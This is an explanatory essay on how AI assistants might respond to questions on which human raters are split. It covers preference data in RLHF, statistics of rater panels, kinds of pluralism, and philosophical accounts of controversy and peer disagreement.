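# How an AI assistant should answer questions on which its human raters were split

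## Split raters and the four ways to answer

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program built on a large language model that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Its developers use human judgments to train it and to test whether a new version is better than the old one. These judgments come from raters, people whom a company pays or invites to read questions and model answers and record what they think.

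When nearly all raters agree, the developer can treat their choice as the target. On some questions, though, raters disagree for good reasons, and would still disagree if they rated more carefully. Suppose a developer asks 100 raters "Should you tell a friend that their partner is cheating?", and 52 answer yes and 48 answer no. (These figures are invented, here and wherever they reappear.) When a user asks the same question, the assistant can pick a side, set out both, report a number or decline to take a position, and the vote alone does not determine which it should do.

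### How judgments become training data

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. It then collects raters' preferences and trains a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those preferences. Finally, it adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn high scores.

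Most preference data consists of comparisons. A rater sees one prompt and two responses and marks which is better, often on a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, though some developers reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The method works because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the winning response is only better than the other one, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong.

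The common type of reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the formula uses only the difference between them. A rater has a 50% chance of choosing either response when the scores are equal, and about an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one when they differ by 2. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices.

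Suppose response A advises telling the friend, response B advises silence, and every rater prefers the response that matches their own opinion. If the developer trains on all 100 votes, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is ln(52/48), or about 0.08, which is almost no preference. Developers commonly keep only the majority label instead. Because that label records that A won but not by how much, a model trained on it can learn to favor A strongly despite the near-tie.

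Real datasets also use far fewer than 100 raters per item. Three raters drawn at random from a population that splits 52 to 48 produce a "yes" majority 53% of the time, so two such panels would disagree about half the time. Filtering rules can then remove a real split from the data or make it look like agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA had three to five raters score each of more than 40,000 comparisons from −3 to 3. It kept the three marks that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those lay more than 2 points apart, since the task might then be "overly subjective". It averaged and rounded the remaining marks, and left ties out of reward-model training. Marks of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2 would therefore be recorded as a clear preference, with both dissenting marks dropped. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset,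 reports that about 10% of samples were removed because raters differed widely, though it acknowledges that such differences can stem from "inherent subjectivity".

Testing uses similar data. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models' responses and vote for one or declare a tie. AI models now do much of the judging in both training and testing because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one from an AI less than a cent. But AI judges don't remove the problem of disagreement. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while the reverse is true of AI feedback, so an AI judge may well favor the same side every time on a question that divides people. He still lists as an open question whether to treat raters' disagreement as noise or signal.

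### Splits over the question and splits over the response

The calculation with A and B assumed that raters prefer the response they agree with, but often they don't. People can be split over the answer to a question without being split over which of two responses is better, and vice versa.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings in two preference datasets and found raters on opposite sides in 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these cases to look for causes. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases, layout in 20% and 32%, and an unclear request in about a fifth. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53, so raters could have split over length without disagreeing about jewellery.

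The opposite pattern appears in politics. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI responses. One type of response gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5% on average, and its approval was less than 10% lower than that of a response that took the rater's side. So people who strongly disagreed about an issue mostly agreed about the response. However, all 20 issues were matters of public policy, and someone asking about a friend's marriage may want a different kind of answer.

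A forced choice also hides the rater who would be content with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three participants to a prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses won a majority. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The 79% may reflect easygoing raters as much as distinct and defensible viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. Still, the average participant accepted nearly two of every three responses, which a question that allows only one winner cannot record.

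In the invented poll, 100 people split 52 to 48 over the answer, but the poll doesn't measure which response they would prefer from an assistant. All 100 might prefer a fair account of both sides, or most might want a plain yes or no, including some who would disagree with it. To find out, a developer has to ask them separately.

### The four behaviours

A verdict commits to one side. For the cheating question, it might read: "Yes, tell them. They are making decisions about their life based on false information, and if they learn later that you knew, your silence will hurt them too. Do it in private and stick to what you saw." A verdict can include reasons and caveats, as long as the reader can tell which side it takes.

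A several-views answer gives two or more positions, with reasons for each, and endorses none: "Some people would tell, because a friend is owed the truth and keeping quiet makes you part of the deception. Others would stay out of it. You may have misread what you saw, or the couple may have an arrangement you know nothing about." If this answer ended with "on balance, tell them", it would be a verdict.

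The assistant can also answer with a number, either a stated share or a credence. A stated share describes how a named group answered, as in "Of 100 raters who considered this question, 52 said yes and 48 said no." A credence is the assistant's own probability that a claim is true, as in "I'd put it at about 70% that telling them is the right thing to do."

Abstention means declining to answer, or declining to take a position, with or without offering other help. An assistant that abstains helpfully might say, "I don't want to make this decision for you. I can go through what you actually know, or help you plan the conversation if you decide to have it." The bare version is the first sentence alone. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusal from avoidance, in which the assistant offers something related but doesn't answer the question.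 In the paper's example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the assistant replies that schools serve children aged 5 to 18.

### Three numbers that look alike

"Yes, 52%" can mean three things. It can be the share of raters who said yes, which one finds by counting them. It can be the assistant's credence that yes is correct. Or it can be a sampling frequency: how often the model answers yes when someone puts the same question to it many times over in fresh conversations. (Language models pick their words partly at random, so repeated runs can differ.)

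How often a model gives an answer, its credence in that answer, and the share of raters who agree with it can differ without contradiction. A model might answer "yes" in 100 runs out of 100, give a credence of 70%, and correctly report that 52 of 100 raters agreed. Share and credence are easiest to tell apart on factual questions, where most people can believe something false. Credence is harder to interpret on moral questions because it presupposes that there is a right answer, which some philosophers deny.

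Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the share of people who gave each verdict with how often models gave it when asked repeatedly. They took 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, with about 32 human judgments each on average, and put every dilemma to each model as many times as people had judged it. Where people nearly all agreed, the models matched them well. Where people were close to evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" answers was off by about 34 percentage points on average. A model that gave the same verdict every time would be off by about 50, so these models were closer to giving one fixed verdict than to matching the human split. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the humans were forum commenters, so the exact figure may not hold for newer models or other raters.

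A model can describe a group's spread of answers in words yet fail to reproduce it in its own answers, so a low match in sampling does not mean that the model lacks the information. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares stating the distribution with repeated sampling on nine tasks. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they stated the distribution. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled; Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second on sampling and last on stating. A model's result on one method therefore cannot replace a test of the other.

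### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want assistants to reflect disagreement usually borrow their terms from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public considers acceptable at a given time. A response meets the definition if it covers every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Both sides of the cheating question easily count as reasonable. Deciding how wide to make the window is hard. A window that is too wide creates false balance by presenting a fringe position as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

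Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone requests. A user might ask what a Catholic priest would advise about the friend, or what a strict utilitarian would. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow. When the requested perspective is a broad label, the answer can stereotype the people in that group.

A model has distributional pluralism, relative to some population, if it is as likely to give each answer as a member of that population would be. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it gives odd results for advice. Out of 100 users who asked about the friend, the model would say "tell them" to around 52 and "don't" to 48, and none would learn that opinion was divided.

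These definitions only partly match the four behaviours. An answer that gives several views is Overton pluralism in a single response. A stated share tells the user how the population split, but a model that always replied "52 said yes and 48 said no" would fail the distributional definition, because it would never give either answer itself. Steerability describes the request more than the reply, since an assistant asked for the priest's view will normally give a verdict, though not its own. The definitions don't cover abstention or a credence, and an unsteered verdict appears only as the contrast to Overton pluralism. The options that Fisher and colleagues list for political questions include some of what is missing. They list refusal, avoidance, a one-sided answer labelled with its slant, and an equivalent of Overton pluralism, but no vote share.

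### Whose votes count

A claim that an assistant "reflects what people think" is incomplete unless it specifies which people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, centres on this issue. For each work, Wu and Bodhwani ask which kind of pluralism it aims at and whose judgments define success: a whole population's, a country's or a subgroup's. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 met their criteria for specifying both.

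The choice matters because an overall figure can hide differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%. Real opinion can also divide this way. A 2024 survey of young Malaysians, which Chua and colleagues cite, found that 49% wanted to keep special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% wanted equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

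The total in the invented poll could also hide a difference between groups. If 40 of 50 younger raters and only 12 of 50 older ones said yes, the total would still be 52, but neither age group would be close to evenly split. The sample answer above therefore reports 52 of 100 raters, which anyone with the votes can check. An answer that said "Most people think you should tell" would be making a claim about everyone based on a four-vote margin among hired raters.

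## Checking that a split is genuine

A vote of 52 to 48 doesn't by itself show that people hold opposed convictions. Some raters may have misread the question or pictured different situations, and others may have had no opinion until someone asked for one. A split is genuine if it remains after errors and vague wording are corrected and missing facts are supplied, and if it would recur with new raters.

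### Counting the raters

Raters are a sample from a larger population, and a small sample can land far from the population's true share. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many samples, it contains the true share about 95% of the time. For small panels, a common choice is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of yes votes, n is the number of raters, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three yes votes out of five give a range of roughly 23% to 88%, so three-quarters of the population could say no, or seven-eighths could say yes. With the same 60% share from 200 raters (120 yes votes), the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%, so there is a real majority and a large minority against it. The invented poll, with 52 yes votes out of 100, gives 42% to 62%. It shows that opinion is divided but not which side is larger. It would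 take about 2,400 raters to establish that a 52% majority is real.

Three to five raters per item are therefore too few to show whether opinion on any one item is close to even. Datasets with so few raters also contain many false splits. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. On 9,000 of them 90% of people agree, and on the other 1,000 people divide evenly. Five random raters will vote 3 to 2 on about 729 of the lopsided questions (8.1%) and 625 of the even ones (62.5%). More than half of the 3–2 votes then come from questions on which 90% of people agree. About 60 of the evenly divided questions will get a unanimous vote.

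Using few raters per item can still make sense when comparing models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated such comparisons. When the metric counted the items on which each model won, a fixed budget was more effective when spread over more items with fewer ratings each. When the metric was the average distance from human scores, reaching significance took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that such estimates can be too low. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the simulation accounted for each rater's habits across items.

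The interval is the better guide to the split on a single question. With 100 raters, the margin is about 10 points either way, and with 400 it is about 5. Putting all 10,000 questions to 200 raters would cost $2 million even at one dollar per judgment, the low end of Lambert's estimate. A cheaper plan is to use small panels to find candidates and send only those to a large panel. In the example, re-rating the 1,354 candidates would cost about $270,000. The plan would miss 375 evenly divided questions whose first five raters voted 4–1 or 5–0.

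### Asking the same people again

A split can recur with new raters even if nobody holds a view. If all 100 raters tossed a coin, a second panel doing the same would also divide about evenly. The developer therefore has to ask some of the original raters again. On a yes-or-no question, raters with settled views will nearly always repeat their answer, while raters who guess will repeat it half the time.

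Raters sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the dilemmas appeared twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same dilemma about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the considerations on each side were closely balanced. Some of these changes may be better judgments after reflection rather than mistakes.

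Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found less stability. For each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, they chose 50 texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Sixteen people labelled the texts twice, two weeks apart. The raters repeated their own label 74% of the time, only slightly more often than two different raters agreed (67%).

A repeat rate of 74% on a yes-or-no question could mean that about half the raters have firm views and the rest guess, or that everyone has a view but gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that retesting could show why raters disagree. If the raters repeated their own answers, they would have different perspectives, and if they also changed their own answers, the item would be unclear or difficult. To test this, two researchers labelled each item as subjective,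 ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed on most of the tasks, and their final labels didn't predict the repeat rates. The study was small, but for now a retest is better at detecting unstable votes than at explaining them.

Few teams have raters relabel their own items. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. When they raised the idea of this kind of relabelling, one researcher replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

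In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on a finding from survey research that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot. These counts cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

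Dropping inconsistent raters can flip the majority verdict. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, it did so on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. That may be partly an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, the filtering could remove lenient raters along with careless ones. It is safer to report the vote with and without the inconsistent raters.

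### Reading the reasons

A rater who answers yes to the cheating question and writes "it's none of your business" has probably clicked the wrong button. One who writes "no, it's only a rumour" has assumed something that isn't in the question. Neither vote is evidence of a conflict of values, but a reader can tell this only from the written reasons.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned this idea into a two-round procedure. Four raters first labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, and explained each label. Later they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. A label counts as an error if the rater who gave it rejects it on review, and as a valid variation if its explanation makes sense.

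Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to separate differences of view from other sources of variation. In their model, rater i's view of item j is

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the view that raters share and δ_ij is this rater's lasting departure from it. The recorded vote also reflects the difficulty of the item, the rater's general habits, and passing causes such as tiredness. The results depended heavily on what counted as a mistake. When it meant departing from the consensus, mistakes clustered on particular items, and the odds of one were about nine times higher on ambiguous items (though the measure of ambiguity itself came from patterns in the labels). When it meant a label that the rater later rejected, the items hardly mattered and the raters differed greatly. A developer who measures error against the majority will therefore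 mistake some minority views for carelessness.

Raters' reasons can also show that they did not disagree. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, raters reviewed the cases where their labels differed and often accepted the other labels as equally correct. Before the review, the share of comments with identical labels ranged from 34% to 82%, depending on the question. After corrections, the share with identical or compatible labels was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and raters still tended to see the other reading as valid.

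### What raters of AI responses disagree about

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement in preference data, grouped into four classes. Length was the most common cause. They studied two datasets, MultiPref, with four raters per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, as mentioned earlier. When they counted only pairs with strong preferences in both directions, the figures fell to 11% and 15%.

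Zhang and colleagues built the list by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement. The table gives the share of the diverging pairs with each cause. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
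| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

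With samples this small, a figure of 20% could be off by about ten points either way, but most causes clearly concern style or an unclear request. The refusals come closest to moral conflict, as when raters disagreed over whether a model should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Many recorded splits are therefore not about values, and a developer who treats every split as a moral controversy will mostly collect arguments about length and formatting. Zhang and colleagues attribute most splits to individual preferences rather than noise, and standard reward models tend to override those preferences by scoring one response clearly higher.

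A recorded split can also mislead because raters who prefer different answers may still accept the same ones, as in Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study. In one example, a user asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Across the study, participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases.

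The instructions may have encouraged this, since they stated that there was no single correct answer and that participants could accept as many responses as they liked. Requiring unanimous acceptance doesn't make the result much more striking. At least two responses met that standard on 21.5% of prompts, and random acceptance at the same overall rate would produce about 18%. The study supports asking raters about acceptability more than it supports any estimate of how often consensus is hidden. In the cheating poll, the extra question would be "Which of these answers would you be content to receive?"

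### Rewording the question and supplying facts

A developer can reword a question without changing its meaning to see whether raters' answers hold. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

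A split may depend on how the question is worded, so half the raters could see a different version. For example, the cheating question could become "Is it all right to keep quiet if your friend's partner is cheating?" If 52% say you should tell your friend under one wording and 30% under the other, neither figure is a stable measure of opinion. With only 50 raters per version, a gap smaller than about 20 points could be due to chance.

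The other way is to make the question more specific. "Friend" might mean someone's closest friend or a colleague, and "should" might mean a duty or just the wiser choice. The apparent purpose of a question can also affect the answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibits.

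A similar test is needed for missing facts. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of pairs of words. They measured how unsure individual raters were about an item separately from how much raters differed from one another. Where individuals were unsure, they added context, which reduced uncertainty on the most ambiguous tenth of items by 26% for toxicity and 21% for word pairs. Where raters differed, they had a new group deliberate and write guidelines, which reduced disagreement on the most divided tenth by 11% for toxicity and 22% for word pairs. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2–4%, so extra information can evidently help people settle on opposite answers.

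For the cheating question, the developer could specify that the user saw the partner kissing someone else and that the couple had agreed to be exclusive. If 90% of raters now say "tell", much of the original split came from doubts about the facts. If they still divide evenly, they probably weigh honesty, loyalty and privacy differently. Even if the added facts bring raters to agree, an assistant can't assume those facts when a user asks the original, vaguer question.

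### Groups that vote together, and who is in the pool

In the example where 40 of 50 younger raters said yes but only 12 of 50 older ones did, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals are 67–89% and 14–37%. Smaller groups are less informative. Five yes votes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. A developer who tries twenty ways of dividing the raters should also expect about one to look significant by chance, so any pattern needs to be confirmed with new raters.

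Demographic groups often explain little of the disagreement between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, reports that group effects depend on the task. For example, race and political attitudes are related to judgments of toxicity, but demographic traits don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. Moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise concludes that, for certain items, individual differences may matter more than raters' recorded characteristics.

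It is therefore worth looking for raters who vote alike across many questions, whatever their age or background. Chew and colleagues propose doing this with raters' explanations, by checking whether some pairs of raters consistently accept each other's explanations after allowing for difficult items and lenient judges. If they do, the raters probably include groups with different but coherent standards. If disagreement depends mostly on the item, the raters are more likely to share a standard and find some items hard to judge.

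The overall vote also depends on how many raters the developer hired from each group. If 80% of the raters had been from the younger group, the same opinions would have produced a yes vote of about 69%. A confidence interval doesn't reveal this problem, because its formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population the developer cares about. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were disproportionately white and young. They also point out that platforms often don't limit how many items one person can label, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset. Some votes may also come from language models, since people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had struggled to stop hired workers from using them.

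### Is disagreement information?

Researchers in natural language processing long assumed that each item had a single true label, and treated disagreement among raters as measurement error. Perspectivists treat it as information about how people see the matter. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which acknowledges disagreement but then takes a majority vote or removes the divided items, from strong perspectivism, which trains on the separate votes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all be valid.

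The main argument for perspectivism is that majority voting repeatedly discards the votes of the same kinds of people. If members of one community recognise an insult that most raters miss, their votes will look like errors. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners couldn't distinguish minority opinions from noise. They also acknowledge the main practical difficulty, which is that developers have traditionally used agreement to catch spam and carelessness, so a developer who keeps every dissenting vote needs another way to catch them. One option is control questions on which no reasonable person would disagree.

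Perspectivists argue about how to represent people's different preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that some votes may not express a preference at all. This is a good reason to retest raters but a poor reason to return to majority labels, which are computed from the same votes and make the meaningless ones impossible to find. Individual votes are easy to keep and can still be checked later.

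The two approaches also differ over clearer instructions. Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions and categories for both ambiguous and subjective tasks. This is plainly right for ambiguous tasks. But if the developer tells raters of the cheating question that honesty outranks privacy, agreement will rise because the votes will now measure how well raters follow the rule. The developer will have settled the moral question without saying so. Guidelines that come out of deliberation carry the same risk, although the raters have at least argued the matter through.

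### Sorting the splits

Harvey and colleagues trace labelling problems to five sources: error, ambiguous instructions, data that lack the necessary information, subjectivity, and raters from the wrong population. The remedies they suggest depend on the source. The table below adapts their approach to questions people ask an assistant. It divides subjectivity into taste and values, and counts guesses as errors because neither guesses nor errors express a view. Several of these problems can affect the same vote, so a developer should deal with the upper rows first and then recount the votes.

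| Source of the split | Example from the cheating poll | Typical sign | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater clicks "yes" and writes "stay out of it" | Raters reject their own answers or fail control questions | Correct or remove those votes, and report the result both ways |
| Vague question | Some raters picture a close friend, others a colleague | Raters agree once the wording is specific | Rewrite the question and ask again; in use, find out which situation the user means |
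| Taste | Raters agree on telling but prefer responses of different lengths | Reasons concern style, and raters accept several responses | Record it as a preference about style, and adapt to the user where possible |
| Unsettled evidence | Raters disagree about whether telling usually ends the friendship | Reasons rest on different factual beliefs | Look for better evidence or people with relevant knowledge, and keep any uncertainty that remains |
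| Conflict of values | Some raters put honesty first, others the couple's privacy | Raters repeat their answers, accept the same facts and still differ | Keep the full vote with a description of the raters, and choose how the assistant should respond |

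## Reasons for taking a side and for holding back

Suppose the developer has reworded the question, retested the raters and removed the mistaken clicks, and 52 of 100 raters still say you should tell your friend while 48 say you shouldn't. The developer now knows that people really do disagree. Whether the assistant should take a side is a separate matter, and the usual argument against it runs like this:

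1. Informed and reasonable people disagree about the question.
2. People should form their own views on such questions, and a verdict from an assistant gets in the way.
3. An assistant gives the same verdict to a very large number of people, so it has far more influence than any one adviser.
4. The assistant should therefore set out the considerations and leave the verdict to the user.

Each premise is true of only some questions. Even where all three are true, they support something weaker than a general rule of silence.

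### Why reasonable people disagree

One might expect two people with the same facts and good reasoning to reach the same answer. The philosopher John Rawls denied this in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He used the term "burdens of judgment" for the causes of disagreement that remain even when everyone is informed, honest and trying to be fair. He listed six, and most of them fit the cheating question:

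- The evidence is complex and conflicting. A late-night message may or may not mean an affair.
- People agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, as with honesty and privacy.
- Concepts are vague at the edges. Some people count flirting online as cheating and others don't.
- Experience affects how people weigh evidence and values. Someone whose own partner deceived them for years may see the case differently from someone whose parents divorced after a friend spoke up.
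- Different kinds of consideration support each side, such as a duty to a friend and the likely harm to the couple's children, and it is hard to compare them.
- No society has room for every value, so its institutions must favour some over others. This concerns laws more than personal advice.

The list explains how raters can split 52 to 48 without either side being careless or acting in bad faith. But Rawls's conclusion was about the state: citizens shouldn't use its power to impose a philosophy of life that others can reasonably reject. He didn't ask them to give up or hide their convictions. Fisher and colleagues, who build on Rawls, hold that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to private actors such as AI developers. That step needs more argument than they give it, because a government can imprison people who disagree with it, whereas a user can ignore an assistant's advice.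 If the burdens of judgment give an assistant a reason to hold back, the reason must be its influence on what people think.

Fisher and colleagues point out that Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. A developer who has only the raters' votes can't assume that the people on both sides are reasonable.

### When a question is open

Teachers face a similar problem. They can teach directively, by endorsing one answer, or nondirectively, by staying neutral. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about which questions teachers should stay neutral on.

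In a 1981 article on controversial issues in the curriculum, Robert Dearden distinguished two tests for whether a question is controversial. Under the behavioural criterion, it is controversial if many people disagree about it. Under the epistemic criterion, it is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Dearden favoured the epistemic criterion, and Michael Hand defended it at length in 2008.

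The behavioural criterion has no natural threshold for how many people must disagree before a question counts as controversial. If a few dissenters are enough, then whether the Holocaust happened is controversial, because some people deny it. Requiring more dissenters doesn't solve the problem, because a false belief can be popular. A panel of 100 raters might well divide evenly over whether 0.999…, with the nines going on for ever, equals 1. It does, and an assistant that presented this as a matter of opinion would mislead people. Agreement among raters doesn't show that a question is settled, either. Raters from a place where nearly everyone eats meat may all say that eating it is fine, although there are serious arguments on both sides.

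By itself, then, a rater split meets only the behavioural criterion, even if it survives rewording, retesting and a larger panel. These checks can show that people hold opposed views, but not that both views are defensible. To find that out, the developer has to read the best reasons on each side and ask whether an informed person could still accept them after hearing the replies. The cheating question seems to pass this test, since "your friend is making decisions on false information" and "you may be wrong, and you can't take it back" are both reasons a sensible person could still accept. Parts of an open question can be settled, however. Hardly anyone would defend passing on a rumour as if it were a fact, and an assistant can say so plainly while staying neutral on the rest.

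The difference between the criteria matters most where experts agree and the public doesn't. Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes these disputes from disputes among experts. Most paid raters are members of the public, so if they split over whether a well-tested vaccine is safe, the developer learns something about public opinion but very little about the vaccine's safety.

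Warnick and Smith (2014) object that defenders of the epistemic criterion treat a matter with many dimensions as if it had only one. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps the criterion for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. Hand (2026), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections and still defends the criterion.

Public reason liberals would limit what schools teach as true to views that politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that the considerations behind their position support following the evidence without that limit. He adds that the position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when it tries to avoid them. The two approaches could lead an assistant to different answers about evolution, which many otherwise reasonable citizens reject.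 An assistant that follows the evidence should state evolution as a fact, and that seems right for a tool that people use to find things out.

Someone still has to judge which views are reasonable, and on moral questions that person's own moral views will affect the result. Counting votes avoids this difficulty, but it measures how many raters hold a view rather than whether the view is reasonable.

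The comparison with schools is also imperfect. Pupils are young, have to attend and depend on the teacher for their marks, while most users are adults who chose to ask. This makes an assistant's verdict easier to justify than a teacher's. On the other hand, a teacher speaks to perhaps thirty pupils at a time, and an assistant's verdict can reach far more people.

### Should a split make the assistant less sure?

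An open question can still have a better answer. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident that you should tell your friend, and it then learns the poll result. Philosophers have studied what a person should do in a similar position, mostly through cases involving an epistemic peer, someone who is as likely as you are to judge the matter correctly.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes two friends who work out in their heads what each of five diners owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired than the other or has drunk more wine. Christensen concludes that each should become much less sure of their own figure and consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

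In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends this position, known as the equal weight view, with an argument about track records. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and at the start you think the two of you are equally good at it. If it were reasonable to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you should expect to have been right in about 70. Elga considers it absurd that you could conclude from this that you were the better judge, without ever finding out which horses won.

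Equal weight doesn't always require a compromise. Under Elga's rule, your confidence in your answer should match the chance you would have given yourself, before working on the problem, of being right if a disagreement like this one arose. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280, you can keep your answer, because you would have expected anyone who gave such an implausible figure to be the one who had made a mistake.

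Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose one person's credence in a claim is 0.8, another's is 0.2, and their shared evidence warrants 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, although only the first has made a mistake. Kelly also imagines two people who misread evidence that warrants 0.3 and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference puts them at 0.8, and it is hard to see how comparing two errors could make that reasonable. Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, under which a person should consider both the original evidence and what other people made of it. If the evidence strongly supports a claim and two peers disagree about it, confidence should drop but stay above 50%.

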